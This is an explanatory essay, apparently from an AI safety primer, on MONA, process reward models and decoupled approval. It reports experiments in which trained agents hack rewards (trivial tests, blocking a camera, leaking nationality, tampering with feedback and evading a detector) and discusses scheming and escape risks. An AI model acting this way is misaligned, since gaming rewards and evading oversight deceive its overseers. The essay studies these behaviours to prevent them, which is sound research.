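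Uesato and colleagues' PRM-RL method uses a process reward model (PRM) to choose each line of a solution. It treats every line as its own episode, so a line gets no credit for making later ones easier. They compared it with ORM-RL, in which an outcome reward model (ORM) picks the best of 96 complete solutions. When both methods started from a model that had imitated people's solutions, PRM-RL got 12.9% of final answers wrong and ORM-RL got 12.7% wrong. Among solutions with right answers, 3.8% of PRM-RL's and 3.4% of ORM-RL's contained a wrong step. We can infer little about safety from these results, because the reward models differed as well as the horizons, and a line of school arithmetic offers few ways to distort the mark for a later line.

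The last combination is less common. Uesato and colleagues point out that a policy that picks each step by its ORM score picks the one with the highest estimated chance of leading to the right answer. Such a policy optimizes over only one step at a time, but the score it uses forecasts the final result. Their own ORM-RL is not an example of this combination, because it ranks whole solutions.

Some recent methods use a short horizon to make feedback more precise. *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) trains a model to add, drop and link pieces of evidence, and gives the tokens of each action only that action's advantage. If the model adds a useless passage and then drops it, training can discourage the first action and encourage the second. *DeepTool* (2026) has the model attempt a single step several times from a reference history, and training compares only those attempts.

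A method's place in the table also depends on how much counts as one step. In the table, each line of a solution is one step, but under MONA's definition, a maths solution with one mark at the end is a single step, so ordinary outcome-based training on it would already have a horizon of one.

### What the agent has an incentive to control

Farquhar and colleagues also express the difference between MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning as a theorem. They draw both as causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The action aᵢ affects the state sᵢ that follows it, which affects the reward rᵢ and the next state, and so on. An agent has an incentive to control something if it could score higher by controlling it directly. By an earlier result in this field, such an incentive exists exactly when arrows lead from the action, through that thing, to a reward the agent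 is optimizing.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, every later reward counts. For any later step j there is a path

aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ

so the agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward. In MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval for step i count. Arrows do not run backwards in time, so no path leads from a later state to either of them. A MONA agent therefore has an incentive to control the state right after its action, its immediate reward and its approval, but nothing later. When it writes tests, the tests still affect the program's score, but that score no longer counts towards the choice of tests.

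The agent still has an incentive to manipulate approval by making the overseer believe that an action is good. The theorem also covers only what training rewards, and a trained network may do things that training never rewarded. An agent could even carry out a multi-step hack by accident, if the first part happened to look good by itself. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than an agent that searches for such hacks.

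### Two experiments with identical rewards

In the Test-driven Development experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a short programming problem and then wrote the program. A fixed copy of the same model checked whether each test had a valid input and the correct expected output. A test earned 1 point for both, 0.3 for one and 0 for neither. The score did not depend on how much of the problem the tests covered. The reward for the program was the share of the ten tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length.

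The test score was weighted at only a tenth of the program score. In the invented example, this weighting would change the returns to 0.59 for thorough tests and 1.08 for easy ones, increasing the advantage of easy tests over the full horizon. Flash was already good at such problems, so to leave room for improvement, the researchers told it that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution. They believe this prompt subtly affected its learning.

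Both training methods used the same rewards. For MONA, the researchers split each attempt into two episodes before the usual update, so that the program's score could not reinforce the tests. They trained ten agents with each method on 649 problems, kept another 500 for evaluation, and measured the programs' true quality with tests that the agents had not written.

Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning earned more reward than the MONA agents, but their programs did worse on the separate tests. The ordinary agents wrote correct tests but often gave them all the same expected output. If a program is supposed to recognize isosceles triangles, for example, ten isosceles triangles make ten valid tests, and a program that always answers "True" passes them all. The MONA agents had also tried easy tests during training, so lack of exposure alone does not explain why they avoided them.

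The agents also found a hack that MONA could not prevent. Some wrote programs with a long chain of if-statements that recognized each test and returned the expected output. This takes only one step, so the horizon makes no difference. The length penalty removed the incentive to do it.

The other experiment, Camera Dropbox, let the researchers vary the horizon over many more steps. An agent moves around a 4×4 grid with two boxes and a hole. It earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for every other move. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in. It earns 0.91 if it pushes in one box after nine other moves, and 1.75 if it pushes in both with 25 other moves.

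The researchers set the approval by calculating how well a policy that pushed in only one box would do from each position. With this approval and a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in one box as intended. As the horizon grew, it blocked the camera more often. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, agents with short horizons often failed to push in any box. Even with large errors, however, some intermediate horizon let the agent do the task well without blocking the camera. Without any approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all.

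In another version, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before the agent learned the hack. Developers of a real system would not know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so they would have to guess cautiously.

The researchers also trained neural networks on this task, and two of the three trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to block the camera. When MONA training started from a policy that always blocked the camera, the agent stopped blocking it and learned to push in one box. This is good evidence that a short horizon changes what training reinforces, as well as what an agent happens to try.

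The team designed these environments, and a third about loan decisions, to make multi-step hacks possible and easy to observe, so the experiments do not show how common such hacks are elsewhere. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for 2025 systems, because developers could still detect and fix most reward hacking, and MONA would often reduce measured performance.

### What goes wrong when step scores are added up

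Adding up step scores over a long horizon can also make a model worse at its task. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (*Stop Summation*, 2025) trained a process reward model on the human labels in PRM800K and used its scores to train small language models on about 8,000 maths problems. When each step's credit was the sum of its own score and all later ones, training collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, one 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on five sets of competition problems had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%.

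A nine-step solution from the training data helps explain the collapse. Its first three steps discuss how to approach the problem, and the other six carry out the calculation, with several mistakes. The PRM gave the discussion high scores, so the first step got a credit of 2.54 despite the later mistakes. The fourth step was also good, but it got −0.17 because of the mistakes that followed it. Training on such credits makes discussion more likely and calculation less likely, until the model discusses the problem without solving it.

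Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with a minimum. Each step up to the worst one gets the worst step's score as its credit, and the steps after it get nothing. For a solution with invented scores of 0.9, 0.8, −0.7 and 0.6, the credits would be:

| Method | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of own and later scores | 1.6 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| Minimum | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0 |
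| Own score only | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.7 | 0.6 |

With the minimum, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 49.3%, slightly more than the 48.3% from training on final answers alone. This method still has a long horizon because a mistake in step 3 lowers the credit for step 1. Myopic training would avoid the inflated total for step 1, but it would still reward safe discussion at every step unless the scores also reflected progress.

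The minimum only delayed reward hacking. By update 270, the model had learned to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The PRM's score for a step doesn't depend on whether anything follows it, and these replies received high scores. A hack this short would work with any optimization horizon. Checking final answers on a tenth of the problems made training stable and raised average accuracy to 53.3%.

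*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also reports that summing step scores lets a model make up for incorrect steps with a few that score highly. One baseline in *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) averages the step scores and combines the average with a check of the final answer. Averaging stops a model from earning more just by writing more steps, but a good step can still offset a bad one. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) reports that interest in process rewards declined once training on outcomes alone had produced strong results, partly because trained process reward models were inaccurate and easy to hack.

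### When do summed step rewards preserve the best outcome?

Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, give an exact condition. Consider every situation an agent could be in, including everything it has done and seen so far. In each one, some actions lead to the highest possible total of step rewards, and some lead to the best possible final outcome. Maximizing the step rewards is certain to preserve the best outcome if and only if, in every situation,

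{best actions for total step reward} ⊆ {best actions for the final outcome}

Any action that is best for the total step score must also be best for the outcome. A tie can break this condition, because the agent may choose the action with the worse outcome. The condition applies only to the total, so an individual step score can be misleading as long as the others compensate for it.

Potential-based shaping is one way to meet the condition. The designer assigns a number, called a potential, to each unfinished solution and rewards each step by the change in potential. Suppose the potential in the baker's problem is the chance of reaching the right answer, using the invented values from earlier: 0.75 at the start, 0.875 after 4×6=24 and 0.125 after 4×6=26. A finished solution has a potential of 0, and a right answer adds 1 to the reward.

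| | Reward for the first line | Reward for the second line | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A (24, then 9) | 0.125 | 1 − 0.875 = 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Solution B (26, then 9) | −0.625 | 1 − 0.125 = 0.875 | 0.25 |
| Solution C (24, then 8) | 0.125 | 0 − 0.875 = −0.875 | −0.75 |

The intermediate potentials cancel out, so every total is the outcome reward minus 0.75, and the ranking of the solutions stays the same. Solution B, despite its two false lines, still gets as much as Solution A. With a horizon of one step, training would discourage the false multiplication, because its reward is −0.625. Over the full horizon, the second line's reward offsets that penalty.

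*PAMT* (2026) uses a similar idea to train models that reason before translating. It rewards each step for the gain in potential and divides that gain evenly among the step's tokens. The gains add up to the difference between the last potential and the first, so a model cannot increase the total by splitting the same reasoning into more steps.

Wu, Wang and Yao tested their condition on a task in which a model pays to use tools that give evidence about a hidden target, then guesses the target. Models trained on outcome rewards made different decisions from models trained on step rewards. When the researchers changed the step rewards to better match the best actions for the outcome, the models' decisions changed accordingly.

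This condition protects the outcome that the trainer measures, which may not be the one the trainer wants. In Test-driven Development, the measured outcome is how many of its own tests the agent passes. Step rewards that perfectly preserved this outcome would also preserve the incentive to write easy tests. MONA gives up the guarantee of the best measured outcome to remove that incentive.

### Karnofsky's hours of hidden thought

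A short optimization horizon can still cover a long period of time. In Karnofsky's version of process-based supervision, which Steven Byrnes reconstructs in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, the AI can spend hours thinking in confinement within a single step, using notes and a saved copy of the internet. Overseers audit a small share of the actions it then proposes, before people or a simple program carry them out. Each audit can reinforce or discourage only what the AI did since its previous proposal, so a good assessment today cannot reinforce an email it sent yesterday.

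Within each period of confinement, the horizon can be long. If the AI tries hundreds of ideas over five hours, training can reinforce an early idea because it led to a better proposal at the end. Nobody has to be able to read this thinking, so Ought's definition would exclude such a system. Karnofsky's version requires that rewards never pass back across an action in the real world. MONA's experiments with language models were similar, since each of the two steps in Test-driven Development could be thousands of tokens long.

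Byrnes expected this arrangement to make an AI much less capable. He compared the AI to an employee who believes, before sending each email, that the world will end as soon as it is sent, and that the boss will then judge whether sending it seemed like a good idea. This employee doesn't care whether the project succeeds, whereas even a lazy one cares a little about next week's meeting.

The overseer must therefore supply all the judgement about what the project needs. Suppose an AI designing an aircraft proposes to ask a bolt supplier what temperature it tempers its steel at. This might be an excellent question, but the overseer would have to know the design very well to tell it apart from many similar questions that would achieve nothing. Or the AI might propose to spend $225 on a laser safety standard because it is unsure about a rule. The overseer cannot tell whether it is really unsure,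 so training rewards whatever explanation sounds best.

Shah was more optimistic, at least about fairly weak systems. In his example, an agent is booking a restaurant table. A careless overseer might approve clicking "Menu", but would probably approve going back at the next step and then clicking "Book". The agent would be inefficient but still useful. This works because the overseer can easily recognize a mistake and see how to correct it, which would be much harder with the aircraft.

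### Does short-sighted training produce a short-sighted system?

Richard Ngo's 2020 essay *Arguments Against Myopic Training* questioned whether the benefits of a short horizon outweighed its drawbacks. An ordinary agent works out for itself which plans lead to reward, but under myopic training a person has to do much of this difficult work, predicting the consequences of possible plans in order to approve the right actions.

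Ngo also argued that anyone who could give perfect approval could give perfect rewards instead, at least when there are few actions. One way to convert an action's approval into a reward is to subtract the best approval available at the next step. Suppose a perfect overseer gives 1.8 to thorough tests and 1.0 to easy ones, and the best approval available at the next and last step is 0.9 after thorough tests and 0.4 after easy ones. The rewards for the tests are then 0.9 and 0.6. An ordinary agent that adds the rewards from both steps gets 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 for thorough tests and 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 for easy ones, so it makes the same choice as the myopic agent.

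One reply was that both points are correct but miss the main benefit, which appears when feedback is imperfect. A small error in a reward can give an agent a reason to do something catastrophic, while a small error in approval probably will not. For example, an agent rewarded for collecting berries may learn that power would help it collect more. A supervisor who approved of whatever led to more berries would teach the same lesson, but one who saw the agent trying to take over the world to get berries would disapprove. The supervisor could also penalize this with a negative reward, so the reply depends on people being better at judging actions than at specifying rewards.

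MONA's experiments support part of this reply. Ngo's conversion assumes perfect feedback, but the test scores in Test-driven Development did not account for coverage. With these imperfect scores, what the agents learned depended on the optimization horizon. The experiments did not test whether an overseer would recognize each step of a more subtle plan.

Ngo also argued that myopic training does not stop an agent from manipulating its supervisor. A critic offered imitation as a counterexample. If the supervisor writes an answer and training rewards the model only for matching it, nobody judges the model's answer by its effects, so the model gains nothing by manipulating the supervisor. Someone else responded that a good imitator might have to reproduce some of the supervisor's thinking, which could include long-term plans.

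Ngo made the more general point that a system trained on one step at a time can still think many steps ahead, which even defenders of myopic training accepted. Under MONA, the system will often need to think ahead, because predicting what an overseer will approve of requires predicting what the overseer expects to happen.

Byrnes argues that such a system would probably also come to care about the future. Its expectations about later events help it predict its next assessment, because the overseer's expectations are partly accurate. A preference for certain later events would therefore often coincide with high scores, and training would strengthen it. Byrnes concedes that if the system ever gave up some of its present score for a later one, training would discourage that. But training would not tend to remove the preference as long as it helps with the next assessment. Present and later scores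 might first conflict in an unfamiliar situation, such as an opportunity to escape, when it would be too late to correct the system. In his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith likewise argues that training on short episodes can make lasting long-term goals more likely if the training is meant to produce long-term optimization.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might choose an action that commits its later self to some goal of its own, even though training gives it no incentive to do so. They do not think this will necessarily happen, and they consider a short horizon a way to influence how an agent treats its own future. Byrnes thought that developers would still have to find a way to shape an AI's motivations directly, and that a short horizon would not make this easier.

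## How far can the judgement of a step depend on results?

An overseer who approves steps in advance still relies on past results, because nobody can recognize a sensible step without knowing what has usually worked. Farquhar and colleagues therefore do not rule out all use of results when they forbid MONA's overseer to check what happened after an action.

Suppose an AI agent that books work trips proposes a flight with a 35-minute connection. An overseer may know from general experience that travellers often miss short connections. The overseer could also predict the effects of this booking from the size of the airport and the time of day, or simulate the journey a thousand times and count the missed flights. Or the overseer could wait and see whether the traveller arrives.

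General experience also comes from outcomes. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trains a model to predict whether an event will happen by a later date, using only the information available at the time of the prediction, and bases the reward on whether the event happened. An overseer could ask such a model about the connection, and its answer would draw on many past events but not on how this trip turned out.

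This distinction gets harder to maintain if the overseer keeps learning from the results of the agent it judges. Suppose the travel company retrains its approval model every week on the scores of the agent's latest trips. A booking's score can't raise the approval given to that booking, but a trick that raised last week's scores will earn more approval this week.

MONA's immediate reward can also depend on real results. David Lindner, one of the researchers, said on the podcast AXRP (2025) that this reward is mostly based on outcomes and is often zero for intermediate plans.

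### Six ways to construct approval

Suppose an agent books a ticket in two steps. It first records the usual fare for the journey as a benchmark, then buys the ticket. Its reward for the ticket is the saving compared with the benchmark. The usual fare is $400 and a suitable ticket costs $350, so the true saving is $50. If the agent instead records a fully flexible fare of $900 as the benchmark, the same ticket appears to save $550. This is a multi-step reward hack, because the agent gets no reward for the false benchmark until it buys the ticket.

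Farquhar and colleagues list six ways an overseer could set the approval for a step like recording the benchmark, ordered roughly from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer arrives at the approval | What training rewards the agent for influencing |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the booking themselves | the overseer's opinion of whether the benchmark would help them |
| Predicts how useful the benchmark will be if the agent continues | the overseer's opinion of whether it would help the agent |
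| Asks a more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market | the predictor's forecast |
| Finishes the booking, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the resulting reward | what the overseer does next, and the saving it produces |
| Has the agent finish the booking in a simulator | the simulated saving, including through the agent's own later steps |
| Has the agent finish the real booking and uses the final reward | the real recorded saving, including through the agent's own later steps |

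An overseer who imagines finishing the booking personally would reject a $900 benchmark, having no use for it. This method is one of the safest, but it is also the most restrictive, because the overseer has to know how to complete the whole plan. If the agent suggested flying to a nearby city and taking a night train, an overseer who didn't know how to book the train might not approve.

Evaluating a plan is usually easier than coming up with one and carrying it out. The overseer can therefore judge whether the agent could make good use of a step without watching what the agent does next. Farquhar and colleagues expect this kind of approval to be the right choice in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments. The agent can still gain by making a bad benchmark look reasonable. Letting the agent explain its choice may help the overseer, but it also gives the agent more opportunity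 to mislead.

A prediction market could assess more complicated plans. Traders would bet on the agent's final reward, and the overseer would approve of steps that raised the price. But a trader who notices the $900 benchmark will expect a large recorded saving and bet on a high reward. The overseer would then reward the hack without knowing about it. A commenter on the researchers' blog post objected to market overseers for this reason, and the reply agreed that individual people might no longer understand the agent's strategy.

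The market in this example accurately forecasts the recorded saving, but that is the wrong thing to forecast. An overseer who predicted it perfectly would also approve of the false benchmark. The first two methods in the table are safer because the overseer asks whether the benchmark is useful for booking a trip, not just what score it will lead to.

If the overseer takes over and finishes the booking, they may complete the hack in good faith. They buy a sensible $350 ticket, and the system records a saving of $550. This method rules out only the hacks that the overseer is very unlikely to complete. It also gives the agent a reason to nudge the overseer towards completing a hack.

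When the agent finishes the booking in a perfect simulator, its incentives are much the same as in ordinary reinforcement learning. An imperfect simulator prevents hacks that depend on what it leaves out. For example, if it includes fares but no refund desks, training cannot reward the agent for exploiting refunds. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a developer could just as well run ordinary reinforcement learning in the simulator. If the agent finishes the real booking and the overseer calculates the approval from the final reward, the method is ordinary reinforcement learning and has no safety benefit.

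They generally expect approval that depends more on outcomes to produce higher measured rewards and less safety. Their expectation rests on an argument about incentives, and they left testing the whole list in a realistic setting to others.

### When a frozen model finishes the task

They did test one outcome-dependent method, in an experiment on loan decisions. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality. It then accepted or rejected the application based only on the rewritten version. The researchers invented the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized the first step for mentioning nationality.

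Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning avoided the penalties but scored higher than should have been possible without knowing the nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality, these agents' scores fell sharply. MONA agents trained on the same rewards scored about 70%, and changing the nationality did not affect their scores.

The researchers then changed how they produced MONA's approval. A model that training did not update read each rewritten application and made the loan decision. The reward for that decision became the approval for the rewriting step. Optimization was still myopic, but the agents quickly learned to pass on information about nationality, and the decisions depended on it again.

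Freezing the second model removes any incentive for the agent to cooperate with its later self, but the agent can still learn what makes the frozen model score well. The travel agent would also have an incentive to do this. If a frozen model always bought a sensible ticket, recording the $900 benchmark would earn the agent $550 of approval. The loan experiment shows that a short optimization horizon is not enough if approval depends on what happens later.

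One of the MONA researchers had previously thought of a similar arrangement for keeping a model's written reasoning honest, in which a weaker model would continue from each step and its final result would provide the reward. In the blog discussion, this researcher said the method might be better grounded in real results than MONA, but the stronger model might manipulate the weaker one into completing a multi-step hack.

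### Rating an action that the agent did not take

Waiting for results also gives an agent time to interfere with its feedback. Suppose the travel agent can edit the form on which travellers rate it. If it edits the form and is then rated for doing so, the edit has already affected the rating.

In a 2020 paper on tampering, Uesato and colleagues proposed decoupled approval, which separates the action the agent takes from the action the supervisor rates. At each step, the agent's policy picks one action to carry out and independently picks another to ask about. The supervisor rates the second action, and training makes that action more or less likely based on the rating.

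Suppose the agent can either compare fares, which deserves a rating of 1, or edit the form, which deserves 0. Editing the form adds 10 to the next rating the system records.

| Action taken | Recorded rating for comparing fares | Recorded rating for editing the form |
|---|---|---|
| Compares fares | 1 | 0 |
| Edits the form | 11 | 10 |

Without decoupling, the agent gets ratings only for the actions it takes. Comparing fares earns 1 and editing the form earns 10, so it learns to edit the form. Suppose instead that the ratings are decoupled and the agent takes each action half the time. The average recorded rating is then (1 + 11)/2 = 6 for comparing fares and (0 + 10)/2 = 5 for editing the form. Comparing fares averages 1 point more, as it would if nobody could edit the form.

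Uesato and colleagues prove this for a common type of training called policy gradient. Write k for the action that the agent asks about, s for the current situation, δ(s, k) for the true rating and c for the amount that tampering adds. The average training update is proportional to

E[δ(s, k) × ∇log π(k | s)] + E[c] × E[∇log π(k | s)]

where ∇log π(k | s) is the change to the network that makes k more likely. The average of this change over all the actions the policy might ask about is zero, since the probabilities must always add up to 1. The second term therefore disappears, and on average training follows the true ratings. The two averages in that term can be separated only because the policy picks k independently of the action it takes.

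The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every rating, whatever the question was about. Uesato and colleagues consider this too strong for many real settings. If the agent could edit the form so that only questions about editing the form got the extra 10 points, the averages would be 1 for comparing fares and 5 for editing, and training would reward tampering.

Their experiments took place in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. The distance between two blocks stored the agent's feedback, so the agent could tamper with it by moving the blocks. The supervisor was a program that did not try to punish tampering. The researchers used two standard learning algorithms, policy gradient and Q-learning.

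| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
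| Feedback that the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Switching to approval with myopic optimization reduced tampering the most. Agents trained this way tampered only when they happened to come across the blocks while collecting apples. Decoupling reduced tampering further. With policy gradient, the rate fell to 6%, the same as for an agent that had nothing to gain from moving the blocks. The penalty failed because an agent trained against the detector learned to evade it and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes, although the detector had caught every case of tampering by a separate agent.

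Decoupling also limits how far feedback can depend on results. If the agent asks about a flight it doesn't book, there is no journey to observe, so the supervisor has to predict how the journey would have gone. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this can make approval harder to give.

### The case for hindsight

An agent can influence predictions, a weakness that observations don't share. Suppose a traveller who uses a wheelchair asks an AI assistant for a hotel without steps. The assistant wrongly says that one hotel has none. The traveller books it, rates the conversation highly, and finds a flight of stairs on arrival. Training on the immediate rating would reward the false statement.

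Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that this happens because the rating depends on the user's expectations, which the assistant has helped to form. They compare two ways of estimating how well a user will do:

foresight value = average benefit, given what the user believes after the conversation

hindsight value = average benefit, given what a separate simulator predicts

In this method, a language model simulates what the user decides and what follows, and the evaluator sees this before giving a rating. The traveller's rating would come after a simulated arrival at the hotel. The simulator may make mistakes, but its prediction of what the hotel is like doesn't depend on what the assistant said about it, so the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating.

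How far ahead the evaluator needs to see depends on how quickly later consequences lose weight. If benefits at each step lie between 0 and 1 and are discounted by γ, stopping after N steps changes the comparison between two assistants by at most

γ^(N+1) / (1−γ)

With γ=0.9, this limit is about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50, compared with a maximum total benefit of 10.

Liang and colleagues tested the method on assistants that recommended products, restaurants and online courses. In the product task, the assistant could see the features of three products, but the shopper could not. The true utility was −1 if the shopper bought a product that didn't meet their requirement and 0 if they bought nothing. If they bought a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price they paid, so paying $125 when a suitable product was available for $100 scored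 0.8.

A larger language model acted as both shopper and evaluator during training. Llama-2-7B reached an average utility of −0.71 when trained with reinforcement learning on immediate ratings, and 0.18 when trained on hindsight ratings. Utility was still 0.12 when the assistant's own, weaker model simulated the consequences, which supports the claim that the simulator need not be very accurate.

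The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with assistants based on Llama-3-8B. The participants rated the service immediately, and those who bought something rated the service again after learning whether the product met their requirement. They could also return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
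|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two assistants about equally until they learned what they had bought. This is good evidence that immediate approval can reward misleading advice, at least when the user depends on the assistant for the facts. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) raises the same concern about user feedback in general, since users' first reactions may differ from what they endorse once they know the results.

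Farquhar and colleagues reply that flattering or misleading a user is a single-step hack, while they are concerned with hacks that take several steps. They cite the loan experiment as an example of how feedback based on results can fail. They would rather use foresight and find other ways to prevent single-step hacks.

The measured result was the one people wanted in only one of the two experiments. Shoppers wanted a product that met their requirements, and the simulator showed whether they had got one. In the loan task, the measured result rewarded using nationality, which the designers wanted to prevent. Hindsight would help the traveller who needs a hotel without steps, but it would make the false benchmark look better, since a simulation of that booking would end with a recorded saving of $550. An evaluator who also saw the usual fare might notice the trick, but the protection would then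 come from understanding the step rather than seeing its result.

The shopping experiments also involved known facts and short-term consequences. Liang and colleagues accept that a simple simulation may not be enough for long, multi-stage processes.

### How much of the result may an overseer see?

In the blog discussion, Rohin Shah, one of the MONA researchers, recommended that overseers of agents that work on computers see the immediate next state, meaning what the screen shows right after the agent's action. If the travel agent clicks a link that should open the booking page and gets an error message instead, the overseer can mark the click down. Shah thought this seemed safe and would prevent many silly mistakes.

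Showing the overseer the state right after an action fits MONA's theory, because a MONA agent already has an incentive to control that state and gains no new reason to influence anything later. But how much the state reveals depends on the size of the step. After a click, the next state is a web page. If a step covered the whole trip, the next state would include the traveller's return home, and the overseer would be judging the outcome. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping steps well below the size at which a single step could do unacceptable harm.

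Someone else in the discussion proposed letting the overseer undo an action after seeing a bad result. Undoing a mistaken booking, for example, doesn't have to change what the agent learns. But if the overseer also lowered the booking's score after seeing the result, the agent would be learning from that result.

Some recent training methods deliberately rely on results. In *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026), a student model tries an action, and a teacher model sees the same situation and the action's result. The student must later act without that information. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) uses the whole completed trajectory. A model predicts what might go wrong in a task before starting it, and a copy of the model that has seen how the attempt went then provides a target for every token of the prediction. This feedback is as fine-grained as possible, but it still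 depends on an observed outcome. For example, if a trip failed because a visa took ten days, training would make a warning about visas more likely.

### Learning approval from earlier attempts

In practice, a trained model may have to supply the overseer's judgement. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) looked at this in the small grid world where an agent can block a camera to get rewarded for two boxes instead of one.

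Heath first checked the original comparison using results that the MONA researchers had released. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning hacked the reward in 91.5% of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7%. With MONA and ideal (exactly calculated) approval, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%. This check confirmed what the released data contain, but it did not involve a new full-length training run.

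The new experiments replaced ideal approval with learned approval. Heath trained two simple classifiers on sampled trajectories, one to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour and the other whether it would lead to hacking. The approval was the first probability minus the second, so an action with a 60% chance of intended behaviour and a 10% chance of hacking would score 0.5. This approval depends on how earlier attempts ended, but not on the result of the action it is scoring.

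The best agent trained this way never hacked the reward, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It did neither in the remaining 88.1% of cases, which Heath attributes mainly to too little training. The agent had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and no run in the new tests had more than 3,072. An agent that can barely push a box into the hole has little chance to block the camera first, so the absence of hacking may reflect the agent's lack of skill more than the safety of learned approval. Longer training could improve its performance on the task or bring the hacking back.

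Most settings also had only one run, so chance could account for some of the differences between them. Heath did not test approval based on simulated results, either with the overseer finishing the task or with the agent finishing it, and proposed both versions as future work. We therefore cannot tell from the experiments whether safety declines along Farquhar and colleagues' list in the order they expect.

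## Where do standard training methods fall between process and outcome?

Most training methods have features of both process-based and outcome-based supervision. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers comes close to pure outcome supervision, and training on human-labelled steps comes close to pure process supervision. The table describes the usual version of each method by how much one judgement covers, what the judgement is about, what it is based on, and how much of what follows an early token can change that token's credit.

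| Method | One judgement covers | Object | Basis | Horizon | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating people's worked solutions | a token | the written method | a person's choice of how to solve it | the token itself | process |
| Imitating the model's own solutions, filtered by answer | a whole solution | the final answer | correctness | the whole solution | outcome |
| Training on human preferences (RLHF, DPO) | a whole reply | the reply | a rater's opinion | the rest of the reply | outcome within a reply, process within a conversation |
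| Feedback from a written constitution | a whole reply | the reply | a model's reading of written principles | the rest of the reply | the same as for human preferences |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | a whole attempt | the final answer or test results | correctness | the whole attempt | outcome |
| Reinforcement learning with a PRM | a step | a line of reasoning | correctness so far | one step or all later steps | process |
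| Choosing between solutions with a PRM | a step, then a whole solution | lines of reasoning | correctness so far | none, because no training takes place | process |
| Reinforcement learning on rubric scores | a criterion, then a whole reply | the result, the method or both | a judge's reading of the criteria | the rest of the reply | mixed |
| Distillation that scores every token | a token | the text | the teacher's probability for the token | often the token itself | process, but the teacher may have learned from outcomes |

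A developer can change many of these entries while keeping the method's name. For example, a PRM trained on rollout labels predicts whether a step will lead to a correct final answer, rather than whether the step itself is correct.

### Is supervised learning the process-based kind?

Uesato and colleagues observe that supervised methods tend to be process-based and reinforcement learning tends to be outcome-based. There are exceptions in both directions, but in their experiments the most process-based method was pure imitation of people's solutions, and the most outcome-based was pure reinforcement learning on final answers.

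| | Process-based | Outcome-based |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | imitating worked solutions | imitating final answers alone, or the model's own solutions filtered by answer |
| Reinforcement learning | rewarding each line for its PRM score | rewarding the final answer |

For the baker's problem, a supervised dataset could contain the full working, 4×6=24 and 24−15=9, or just the answer, 9. Training on either is supervised learning, but the answer alone gives the model no information about how to reach it.

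Filtered imitation is harder to recognize as outcome-based. In the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), a 2022 method that Uesato and colleagues also used, a model writes solutions, a program discards those with wrong answers, and the model learns to imitate the rest. Repeating these steps is a form of expert iteration, which alternates between finding outputs better than the model's usual ones and training the model to produce them.

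The training step is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, yet it closely matches a simple kind of reinforcement learning, whose average update is proportional to

E[R(y) × ∇log π(y | x)]

Here R(y) is the reward for solution y, and ∇log π(y | x) is the change to the network that makes y more likely. If R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, wrong solutions add nothing to the average, and each right solution contributes ∇log π(y | x), which is the update for imitating it. The reward-based update therefore matches imitation of the right solutions as long as the solutions come from the current version of the model. The two match less closely if training reuses old solutions.

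In the baker's problem, the filter keeps the flawed Solution B as well as Solution A. Each token has its own target, as in any imitation training, but the final answer determines whether the model is trained on that target.

### The same loss with different data

Uesato and colleagues conclude that how process-based a model's training was depends on the whole procedure that supplied its data, which the code often does not fully describe. In their experiments, one model imitated people's solutions and another learned from final answers. Both trained with the same loss, which raises the probability of every token in a set of written solutions, but the solutions came from different sources. Among solutions that reached the right answer, 19.8% of the second model's contained a wrong step, compared with 11.4% of the first's, a difference nobody could have predicted from the loss function.

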